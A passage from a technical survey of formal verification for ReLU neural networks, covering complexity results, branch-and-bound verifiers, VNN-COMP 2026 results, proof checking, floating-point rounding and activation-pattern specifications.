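To show that output reachability is NP-hard, we translate the NP-complete problem 3SAT into it. An instance of 3SAT is a formula such as

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄),

which Bollig uses as an example. Each bracket is a clause with three parts, and each part is a letter or a negated letter. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the letters makes every clause true.

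The network has one input xᵢ for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The value of a negated letter is 1 − xᵢ. For each clause, the network computes

c = 1 − max(0, 1 − the sum of the values of its three parts).

In the clause ¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃, the parts have the values 1 − x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₃, so the ReLU neuron's total input is x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1. The clause is false only when X₁ and X₃ are true and X₂ is false:

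| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Total input | ReLU output | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

An output y adds the values of all the clauses, so when every input is 0 or 1, y is the number of true clauses. We require y = 3. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives y = 3, so the formula is satisfiable.

However, the inputs could also lie between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, the three parts of each clause add up to 1½, so every clause has the value 1. This would happen even for a formula that no assignment satisfies. Sälzer and Lange therefore add an output for each input,

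zᵢ = max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½) − ½,

which is 0 exactly when xᵢ is 0 or 1, and require every zᵢ to be 0. The suitable inputs are now exactly the satisfying assignments. Since the network's size is polynomial in the length of the formula, a polynomial-time algorithm for output reachability would also solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

The 2017 proof used a different expression for this purpose, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1), where ε is a small number, and required the result to be between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange found that every x from 0 to 1 passes this test, so it does not exclude the input in which every value is ½. Katz and colleagues fixed this part of their proof in a later version, but not the part about membership in NP.

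A similar encoding works for strict conditionals in on/off networks, where inputs are already 0 or 1. The clause above becomes a neuron with threshold 1 and the same total, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1, which turns on exactly when the clause is false. The constant −1 is the weight from an extra input neuron called start. Any clause neuron that turns on also turns on a final neuron called fail, so the strict conditional from start to fail is true exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

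### Counterexamples and proofs of safety

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The claim that none exists belongs to coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. Here the certificate is a counterexample, which is easy to check once someone finds it. Bollig shows that checking such claims for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. A proof of safety may have to rule out an enormous number of activation patterns, and unless NP = coNP, no form of certificate is short for every safe network.

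Some questions are harder still. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) traces the method of guessing a pattern to a 1985 theorem by Sontag, which says that statements involving only addition and comparison of real numbers become harder to decide each time they alternate between "there is" and "for every". For example, a network has a backdoor if there is a trigger that produces the attacker's chosen result for every input. Wurm proves that detecting triggers built from a finite set of values is complete for the level above NP and coNP. Under a standard assumption, a polynomial number of robustness checks cannot answer this question.

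The method also requires fixed weights. If hardware faults can change the weights, the constraints multiply unknown weights by unknown activations and are no longer linear. Wurm shows that verification is then as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations over the real numbers, even in networks where every neuron computes the identity function.

### How simple can a hard network be?

Sälzer and Lange show that output reachability is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They combine all the requirements for a formula with n letters into the single number

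|x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − (the sum of the ReLU outputs for the clauses),

and require it to equal n/2, with every input between 0 and 1. The absolute values add up to n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and a false clause would reduce the total. In another version of the proof, all weights and biases come from a set of just three numbers: one negative, one positive and zero.

Deciding whether a hidden neuron can ever be active becomes hard in the second hidden layer. In the first layer, a neuron's total is a weighted sum of inputs, so we can maximize it by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the total larger. In the second layer, the total is a weighted sum of ReLUs. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that deciding whether such a sum can be positive is NP-complete.

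The proof uses graphs whose edges have positive or negative weights. The task is to split the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per node, and its first layer uses two ReLUs per edge to compute the difference |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The second-layer neuron multiplies each difference by its edge's weight and adds the results. Suppose the edges ab and ac have weight 1 and bc has weight −3. Separating a from b and c corresponds to the input (1, 0, 0) and gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the neuron can be active. Separating b or c gives 1 − 3 = −2. If no split has a positive total, no other input does either, because the total for any input is a combination of the split totals with non-negative coefficients. A graph with n nodes has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible splits.

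Froese and colleagues also show that limiting the check to a small region, such as a tiny ball around one image, does not make it easier in the worst case.

Having few inputs helps if the network is also shallow. With one hidden layer of m neurons and d inputs, the algorithm of Froese and colleagues examines at most about 2mᵈ⁻¹ directions in the input space, which is polynomial in m for any fixed d. But *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under a standard assumption, the exponent has to grow with d. The same paper proves that even approximating a network's maximum output to within any constant factor is NP-hard. In deep networks, having few inputs is not enough, since *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for networks with only four neurons per layer.

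### Quantised networks

The results so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers in a limited number of bits and round their calculations. A network that calculates this way is called quantised. Rounding can invalidate a guarantee proved for exact arithmetic, so it matters whether quantised networks are harder to verify.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) compares the linear constraints used above with bit-vector constraints, which can refer to individual bits. For example, a bit-vector constraint can require that the last bit of an input is 0, which selects scattered values that no list of linear inequalities can describe. The paper also distinguishes networks whose weights are already in the format from networks with exact rational weights, where the problem specifies the format separately.

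| Weights and format | Linear constraints | Bit-vector constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, floating-point format with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

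PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and is probably larger. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponentially long certificates.

If the weights are already in the number format, it is easy to prove that the problem is in NP, because an input has a limited number of bits and can serve as the certificate. The problem is still NP-hard, because the 3SAT construction uses only simple numbers such as 0, ½ and 1, which almost every format can represent exactly.

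The PSPACE-hardness result comes from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020). Alsmann and colleagues think many people have misread it as showing that quantisation itself makes verification harder, and they attribute the added difficulty to bit-vector constraints. Their table suggests that those constraints are only part of the cause, since the problem stays NP-complete when the weights are already in the format. The other part is that the problem gives the format's width as a number. Writing the width "1,000,000" takes only seven digits, but each input number in that format has a million bits. An input can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem's description, which is too long to serve as a short certificate.

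For fixed-point formats, Alsmann and colleagues prove the upper bound with an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs one bit at a time, starting with the least significant. It guesses the activation pattern at the start and then stores only that pattern, its position, the carries and some information about rounding. Floating-point addition must first shift one number to align it with the other, and the automaton would have to store all the bits in between. If the exponent width is constant, the shift is bounded. Otherwise it can be exponentially long, and it is still open whether the general problem is in PSPACE.

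A weak point in the NP-completeness proof for linear constraints with a separate format is its assumption that one can round the weights to the format in polynomial time. In a format with a million fractional bits, just writing out the rounded value of ⅓ takes about a million bits. This does not matter for ordinary hardware, which uses 8 to 64 bits.

### What hardness implies for a particular network

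Unless P = NP, every verifier that always gives the right answer must take more than polynomial time on some family of networks. We can't infer from this how long a verifier will take on any particular network. The proofs use networks designed to encode a formula or a graph, and trained networks may be much easier to check.

One might hope that the hard networks depend on exact weights, so that a little random noise would make them easy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that this is not true in general. The proof starts from the fact that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3SAT formulas from those in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. It translates a formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer whose maximum output is

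(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of false clauses that any assignment achieves. The maximum is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 3m/10 for the others, so the gap between them grows in proportion to m.

Soltanalian then adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The noise's total effect also grows in proportion to m, but it is small enough that the correct answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). A verifier that was always correct and took polynomial time on average for every such noisy network would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

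Soltanalian stresses that the original networks are still worst cases, and that the theorem does not predict how long verification takes for trained networks. The theorem also does not rule out fast methods for networks with a special architecture, or for those that training has left with a wide margin between their outputs and the unsafe ones.

The check is also easier when a network has few unstable neurons. A stable neuron is either active for every input in the given set or inactive for every one, so we don't need to guess its state. If a network has 10,000 ReLU neurons and we know that all but 20 are stable, at most 2²⁰ patterns remain (about a million), and each takes one linear program to check. Identifying every stable neuron is itself a hard problem, but a quick calculation that identifies most of them can be enough.

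## How do verification programs find out which neurons can become active?

Verification programs first quickly compute a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's total input. These bounds often show that the neuron is stable. If the program still can't settle the question because other neurons could be either active or inactive, it picks one of them, treats the two possibilities as separate cases, and computes new bounds in each.

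### Bounds on a neuron's total

Take a ReLU network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and three neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 3).

Can any input activate y, that is, make it positive? The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each total from the ranges of the values that go into it:

| Neuron | Total lies between | Output lies between | Status |
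|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | stable (active) |
| h₂ | −1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | undecided |
| y | −2 and 1 | 0 and 1 | undecided |

The upper bound for y is too high. A total of 1 would require h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, but h₁ is 3 only when both inputs are 1, and then h₂ is 0. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same inputs. A neuron that the bounds leave undecided may therefore still be stable.

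We get a better bound by keeping the formulas. Since h₁ is stable, it equals x₁ + x₂ + 1 on every allowed input. For an undecided neuron whose total z lies between l and u, a straight line gives an upper bound:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For h₂, this bound is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The total at y is then at most

(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − 3 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.5,

which never exceeds 0.5. This improves on 1 but still leaves y undecided.

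### Splitting on a neuron

Now consider the two cases for h₂ separately.

- If h₂ is active, it equals x₁ − x₂, and the total at y is (x₁ + x₂ + 1) + (x₁ − x₂) − 3 = 2x₁ − 2. This is never positive, because x₁ is at most 1.
- If h₂ is inactive, it equals 0, and the total at y is x₁ + x₂ − 2. This is never positive either.

So no allowed input activates y. If y were a hidden neuron in a larger network, we could delete it without changing any output on these inputs.

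The split works because each case turns the ReLU into a linear function, and x₂ then cancels out. Splitting would not have helped with intervals alone, because in the active case they would still allow h₁ to be as high as 3 and h₂ as high as 1.

The general procedure is known as branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on every neuron's total and mark the stable neurons.
2. If the bounds on the output rule out a counterexample, this case is finished.
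3. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron and create two new cases, one where its total is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0.
4. Discard any case whose conditions contradict each other, and repeat the procedure for the rest.

Most programs also look for a counterexample directly, because finding one ends the search. When a case has no undecided neurons left, a single linear program settles it. In exact arithmetic, the procedure therefore always ends with the right answer, but the number of cases can double with every split. Such growth is expected because the problem is NP-complete.

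A program can split the range of an input instead of splitting a neuron. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) says that the program α,β-CROWN does this for networks with few inputs. In our example, this method would never finish, because however small we make the box of inputs containing the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, the straight-line bound at that corner stays slightly above 0.

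### What the programs record about hidden neurons

The programs differ mainly in how they compute bounds and what they store about each neuron.

Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017 as an extension of the simplex method for linear programs. It stores a neuron's total and its output as separate variables and at first lets them violate the ReLU equation. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits on a neuron only if that neuron has needed too many repairs. Its successor, Marabou, started as a new implementation of Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Marabou also uses straight-line bounds and works on several cases in parallel. For each case, it stores the bounds on every neuron and the splits that led to that case.

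α,β-CROWN stores two linear functions for each neuron, one that is never below the neuron's value and one that is never above it. The bound (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 on h₂ is an example of the former. For the latter, any function αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do, and the program adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β in its name stands for multipliers that bring in the conditions from earlier splits, such as x₁ ≥ x₂. These calculations suit graphics processors (GPUs), which can handle many cases at once.

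Other programs compute the set of all values that the neurons in a layer can take together. In the example, the pairs (h₁, h₂) fill a triangle with corners (1, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 1). Since h₁ + h₂ is at most 3 in this triangle, y is never positive. Interval arithmetic replaces the triangle with a rectangle that includes the point (3, 1), which no input produces. Exact sets take a lot of computation in large networks, because each undecided neuron can split a set in two. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes several programs of this type. CORA encloses the exact set in a zonotope, a symmetric shape that takes little computation to work with. NNV and nnenum use "star sets", which can be exact, and NNV can construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property.

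NeuralSAT uses the search method of SAT solvers, programs that look for an assignment that makes a propositional formula true. It has one variable per neuron, which is true if the neuron is active, so each step of the search corresponds to a partial activation pattern. If the bounds show that no counterexample has neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive, NeuralSAT adds the clause "neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 7 is active". This technique, called clause learning, rules out the combination in the rest of the search.

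Duong and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with four hidden neurons, where the property to verify is that the first output always exceeds the second. The initial bounds leave all four neurons undecided, but a linear program raises the lower bound of one neuron's total from −0.16 to 0, which makes that neuron stable. The verifier then splits on another neuron. If that neuron is inactive, the first output exceeds the second by at least 0.0001, so there is no counterexample. The verifier learns the clause that the neuron is active and continues with that case. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the original NeuralSAT paper, suggests that users could examine sets of conflicting clauses to understand why a property holds.

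These records don't list the neurons that can become active. They apply only to the given set of inputs, and often only to one case within it. A program may also prove its property early and leave thousands of neurons undecided. Checking a particular neuron takes a separate search with that neuron as the output, as we did with y.

### How much do stable neurons help?

Duong and colleagues extended NeuralSAT to look for more stable neurons during the search. The extended program, VeriStable, selects up to 64 undecided neurons, preferring those with a bound close to zero, and uses an optimization solver to tighten their bounds. A neuron that is undecided for the full set of inputs may be stable in one of the cases the search considers, and the program then doesn't need to split on that neuron within that case. Earlier work had increased the number of stable neurons by training or modifying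 the network, which meant verifying a different network from the original.

The tests of VeriStable used 51 difficult problems about networks that recognize handwritten digits, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem. They also covered two other additions: working on many cases in parallel, and restarting the search while keeping the learned clauses.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 |
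| with stabilization | 6 |
| with parallel search | 14 |
| with parallel search and restarts | 17 |
| with parallel search and stabilization | 38 |
| with all three | 48 |

Stabilization alone solved only two more problems, but it helped the parallel version solve 24 more and the version with restarts solve 31 more. Duong and colleagues explain that stable neurons make the search tree narrower, so a parallel search covers more of it at once.

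α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the same problems, but the comparison is not entirely fair to it. Duong and colleagues had removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or another program, MN-BaB, could solve within 200 seconds. On the other benchmarks in their study, which came from the 2022 competition, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN proved exactly the same number of properties, 392 each. The experiment is better evidence that stability helps NeuralSAT than that VeriStable was the best program.

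Whether a neuron is stable depends on how the network computes its function, and two networks that compute the same function can differ in this respect. For instance, we could replace the stable neuron h₁ with

2 + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

This has the same value on every input, but neither of its two neurons is stable. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes verification problems harder by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in a benchmark that includes such networks, and NeuralSAT solved 108.

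### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these programs, has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 edition had thirteen programs and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. A program solves a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample within the time limit. These were the six highest-scoring programs:

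| Program | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalized answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,991 (59%) | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 (53%) | 878 | 898 | 1 |

The penalized answers include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, and 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 came from one benchmark. Marabou did not take part. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

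Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately simple program, SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and computes straight-line bounds but never splits. It still solved 46% of the problems. On the networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all of them. Proving most of these properties therefore took more than one round of bounds.

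The benchmarks vary widely in size and in what they ask:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the network gives suitable turn advice throughout a range of flight situations | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples for 186 problems |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | sentences in a region around a given one and its rewordings stay in the same class | 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples for 1,080 problems |
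| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | small changes to an image do not change its class | 139 proofs and 39 counterexamples for 200 problems |
| VGG16 | 138 million | changes to between one and all of an image's pixels do not change its class | 18 proofs for 18 problems |

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, the runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds.

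The competition also included 100 random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 letters, encoded as networks using the construction from the previous section. Four programs solved all of them, which is compatible with the problem being hard in the worst case.

VGG16, an image classifier, was the largest network in the competition. The 18 proofs by α,β-CROWN each cover one set of altered images. They do not show that the network classifies any other image correctly, or that it withstands larger changes.

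The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. If an image changes only slightly, nearly all the neurons of a large network may be stable, leaving few to split on. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers with at most 1.7 million parameters and most weights restricted to +1 and −1. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 properties, but no program could prove any of the other nine.

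Networks trained to be easy to verify can still be hard to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method designed for this purpose and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%. This kind of training also lowers accuracy. One of the networks, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, classified 57% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify robustness for only 35% of the test images.

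The shares of solved problems in the table are not estimates of how often verification succeeds in practice, because the people who proposed the benchmarks often removed problems that were too easy, and they chose networks that the programs could at least attempt.

### Checking a proof of safety

A counterexample is easy to check, but a program that reports that no counterexample exists usually gives no evidence for it. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out that leading verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and that researchers have repeatedly found bugs in them.

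The competition can expose a false claim of safety only if some other program finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and reports a property as proved if all the outputs it finds satisfy it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition counted 204 of them as proofs. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the competition could not confirm them because the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the images for which they could find a counterexample.

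The remedy is for the verifier to write down a proof that a much simpler program can check. For our example, the proof is a small tree. Its root splits on h₂, and each of its two leaves contains multipliers that derive a contradiction:

- If h₂ is active, a counterexample needs 2x₁ − 2 > 0. Multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts this.
- If h₂ is inactive, a counterexample needs x₁ + x₂ − 2 > 0. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, each multiplied by 1, gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, again a contradiction.

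The checker only has to confirm that the splits cover all cases and that the multipliers work, regardless of how the verifier found them.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proofs of this kind for Marabou. The checker goes through the tree and adds up multiples of the constraints without division, which makes it less prone to numerical errors than the verifier. If rounding has led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at the corresponding leaf and the user gets a warning. However, the proofs can become large because the tree grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

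The checker could contain mistakes too. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and is also written in C++. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) rewrites it in Imandra, a system for both programming and proving theorems, and proves that any certificate the new checker accepts is correct. Similarly, *TorchLean* (2026) treats outside verifiers as untrusted and uses the proof assistant Lean to check the bounds and certificates they export.

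*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* defines a proof format that does not depend on a particular verifier, in which each proof is a tree of activation patterns. It also gives an algorithm for checking these proofs and proves that the algorithm is correct. A shared format could let the competition check every claim of safety, but Ladner and colleagues still describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

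### Exact proofs and rounded calculations

The example also shows how rounding can invalidate a guarantee. We have proved that y is never positive. Now let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 21/2⁵⁵, which is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and calculate in double precision, the standard 64-bit number format. Rounding to the nearest available number at each step and adding from left to right, we get

h₁ = 2 + 2⁻⁵⁰

h₂ = 1 − 5/2⁵³

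h₁ + h₂ = 3 + 2⁻⁵¹

y = 2⁻⁵¹.

So the computed value of y is positive, although the exact value is 0. If the computer adds x₁ and 1 first and then x₂, it gets h₁ = 2 + 2⁻⁵¹ and y = 0. Whether this input activates y therefore depends on the order of the two additions.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies the order of operations and the precision of the number format as the two main problems with floating-point arithmetic. In its example of the first problem, double-precision arithmetic that always rounds down gives 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. The order of operations may differ between processors and software libraries, so a guarantee that holds on one machine can fail on another.

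This problem is separate from rounding errors inside the verifier. A proof checker can catch those errors, but the proof it accepts is still about exact arithmetic.

Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules in 2026 partly because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so two programs could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The input must now satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organizers calculate the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses its constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the program that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a program that claimed a proof. The organizers acknowledge that their own calculation also involves rounding, so the answer in borderline cases depends on the software.

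Proving a guarantee with a margin can protect it from rounding errors. In the example, these errors add up to less than 10⁻¹⁵, so a computer using double precision will never produce a value of y above 10⁻¹⁵, in whatever order it does the arithmetic. Larger networks need a larger margin because errors accumulate over more operations. A verifier can also include rounding in its bounds. PyRAT's developers say it does this on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for GPUs.

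A more direct approach is to verify the program that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) turns networks into C code, which general-purpose software verifiers can analyse, including its floating-point rounding. Its benchmark contains 912 programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks.

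## Can a pattern of active neurons specify or explain a prediction?

No known formula over pixels defines a handwritten 1, so a verifier cannot directly check that a network recognizes one. A specification can instead describe inputs by the hidden neurons they activate, stating that the network answers "1" whenever certain neurons are on and certain others are off. A verifier can then try to prove this for every input that produces this pattern.

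### From a pattern to a region of inputs

A partial activation pattern requires some neurons to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free. In the bird network, the pattern "bird on, penguin off" guarantees that the flies neuron is active. Neither condition is enough alone. The input {bird, penguin} has bird on, and the empty input has penguin off, but neither input activates flies. The guarantee works like a strict conditional, except that its premise can also require neurons to be off.

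Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this approach for ReLU networks. Their running example has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b₁ = max(0, 0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂)

b₂ = max(0, 0.1a₂ − 0.5a₁).

The network predicts class 1 if b₁ > b₂. Inputs follow the pattern "a₁ on, a₂ off" when x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which describes a wedge in the plane. For all of these inputs, b₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and b₂ = 0, so the network predicts class 1. An input can also get class 1 without following the pattern, as (1, 0) does by activating both a₁ and a₂.

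Each neuron in a pattern adds one linear inequality on the inputs, provided the pattern also fixes every neuron that feeds into it. The region is then convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A pattern that fixes only neurons in a later layer generally covers several convex regions. For instance, the pattern "b₁ on" covers every class 1 input in the example, whether a₂ is on or off.

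To prove the guarantee, a verifier searches for an input that follows the pattern but gets another label. It does not need to split on neurons that the pattern fixes, so longer patterns tend to be easier to verify, but they cover fewer inputs.

### Finding patterns and proving them

Gopinath and colleagues found patterns in two ways. In the first, a program records the state of every neuron for a single input. It then frees whole layers, beginning with the last, as long as Reluplex can still prove the label. When freeing a layer breaks the proof, the program restores that layer and tries to free its neurons one at a time. Starting from (1, −1) in the example, we can free b₁ and b₂, but we must keep both a₁ and a₂ fixed to prove the label.

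The second method records the states of one layer's neurons for a large number of inputs and trains a decision tree on them. Each branching point tests whether one neuron is on, and each leaf gives a label, so every path through the tree is a candidate pattern. The method discards paths that have exceptions in the data and uses Reluplex to try to prove the others. If a proof fails, the method fixes the states of more neurons in the layer and tries again.

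They tested this on one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. In the fifth layer, the tree found a pattern for "clear of conflict", the advice that no turn is needed. About 109,000 of 384,221 recorded inputs followed this pattern, but Reluplex could prove only a stricter version that fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Reluplex also proved 3,600 narrower patterns that fix neurons in all layers up to the fifth, each in about a minute.

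A proved pattern can also serve as an intermediate step in a proof. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove directly that the network advises "clear of conflict" throughout a range of flight situations. It took two minutes to prove that all these situations lead to the strengthened pattern, and five to prove that the pattern leads to the advice. Verifiers are now much faster, so this saving matters less for such a small network.

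The first method gave uneven results on a network of ten layers with ten neurons each, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. One pattern for the digit 6 covered 3,904 training images, while a pattern for the digit 9 fixed all 100 neurons and covered only the image it came from.

Some uses of these patterns do not need a proof. For a larger digit classifier, Gopinath and colleagues tested the patterns on 5,000 images without proving that they always held. If an image followed a reliable pattern in an early layer, the program returned the label associated with that pattern without running the remaining layers. This cut the average running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

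*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that now includes these methods. The tool's rules can refer to neurons' values as well as to whether they are on. *Prophecy* (Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2026) lists monitoring a network while it runs and repairing it among the applications. *LogicXGNN* (2025) also trains decision trees on activation patterns, to explain networks that classify graphs.

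### Patterns instead of neighbourhoods

Most verification work on image classifiers tries to prove robustness in a small neighbourhood of a reference image. Distance usually means the largest change in any pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, point out that such neighbourhoods contain almost no real images. The 2021 verification competition allowed a distance of at most 0.05 on MNIST, but any two images of the same digit are further apart than that. Even verifying a neighbourhood around every training image would therefore give no guarantee for the test images. Enlarging the neighbourhoods does not solve the problem, because they can then include images that the network misclassifies. In one case, the network took an altered image of a 1 for an 8, although it was only 0.2 away from the original, much closer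 than the test image to be verified.

They propose to specify each digit by a pattern that its images share. For each neuron, they count how many training images of the digit activate it and compare the share with a number δ:

- if it is at least δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be on
- if it is at most 1 − δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be off
- otherwise the neuron is free.

With δ = 1, the pattern fixes only the neurons on which all the training images agree. Lowering δ fixes more neurons and makes the region smaller. Adding up their results for the ten digits on the 10,000 test images shows the effect:

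| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The network had four layers of 256 neurons. Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that if an input follows the δ = 0.99 pattern for the digit 1, the network labels it a 1, however far the input is from any training image. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow this pattern. The paper's abstract gives this 84% as a figure for MNIST, but it describes only the digit 1.

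They also checked whether an input can follow the patterns of two digits at once. They constructed such an input for every pair of digits with δ = 1, but proved that none exists for any pair with δ = 0.99. Some of these proofs needed no search, because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off.

### How many neurons does the proof need?

Statistical patterns may fix many neurons that the proof does not need. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, therefore look for minimal patterns, in which freeing any further neuron would break the guarantee. They compare three algorithms:

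- Coarsen tries to free each neuron in turn and keeps it free if Marabou can still prove the label. One pass is enough, because freeing neurons only adds inputs to the region. If the proof needs a neuron at one stage, it still needs that neuron later.
- StochCoarsen frees a random group of neurons at each attempt, which takes far fewer calls to Marabou.
- OptAdvPrune generates adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the network misclassifies. It keeps the neurons whose state in at least one example differs from the pattern, and leaves verification until the end.

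These are the results for the digit 0, on the same type of network as in 2022:

| Method | Neurons fixed | Calls to Marabou | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

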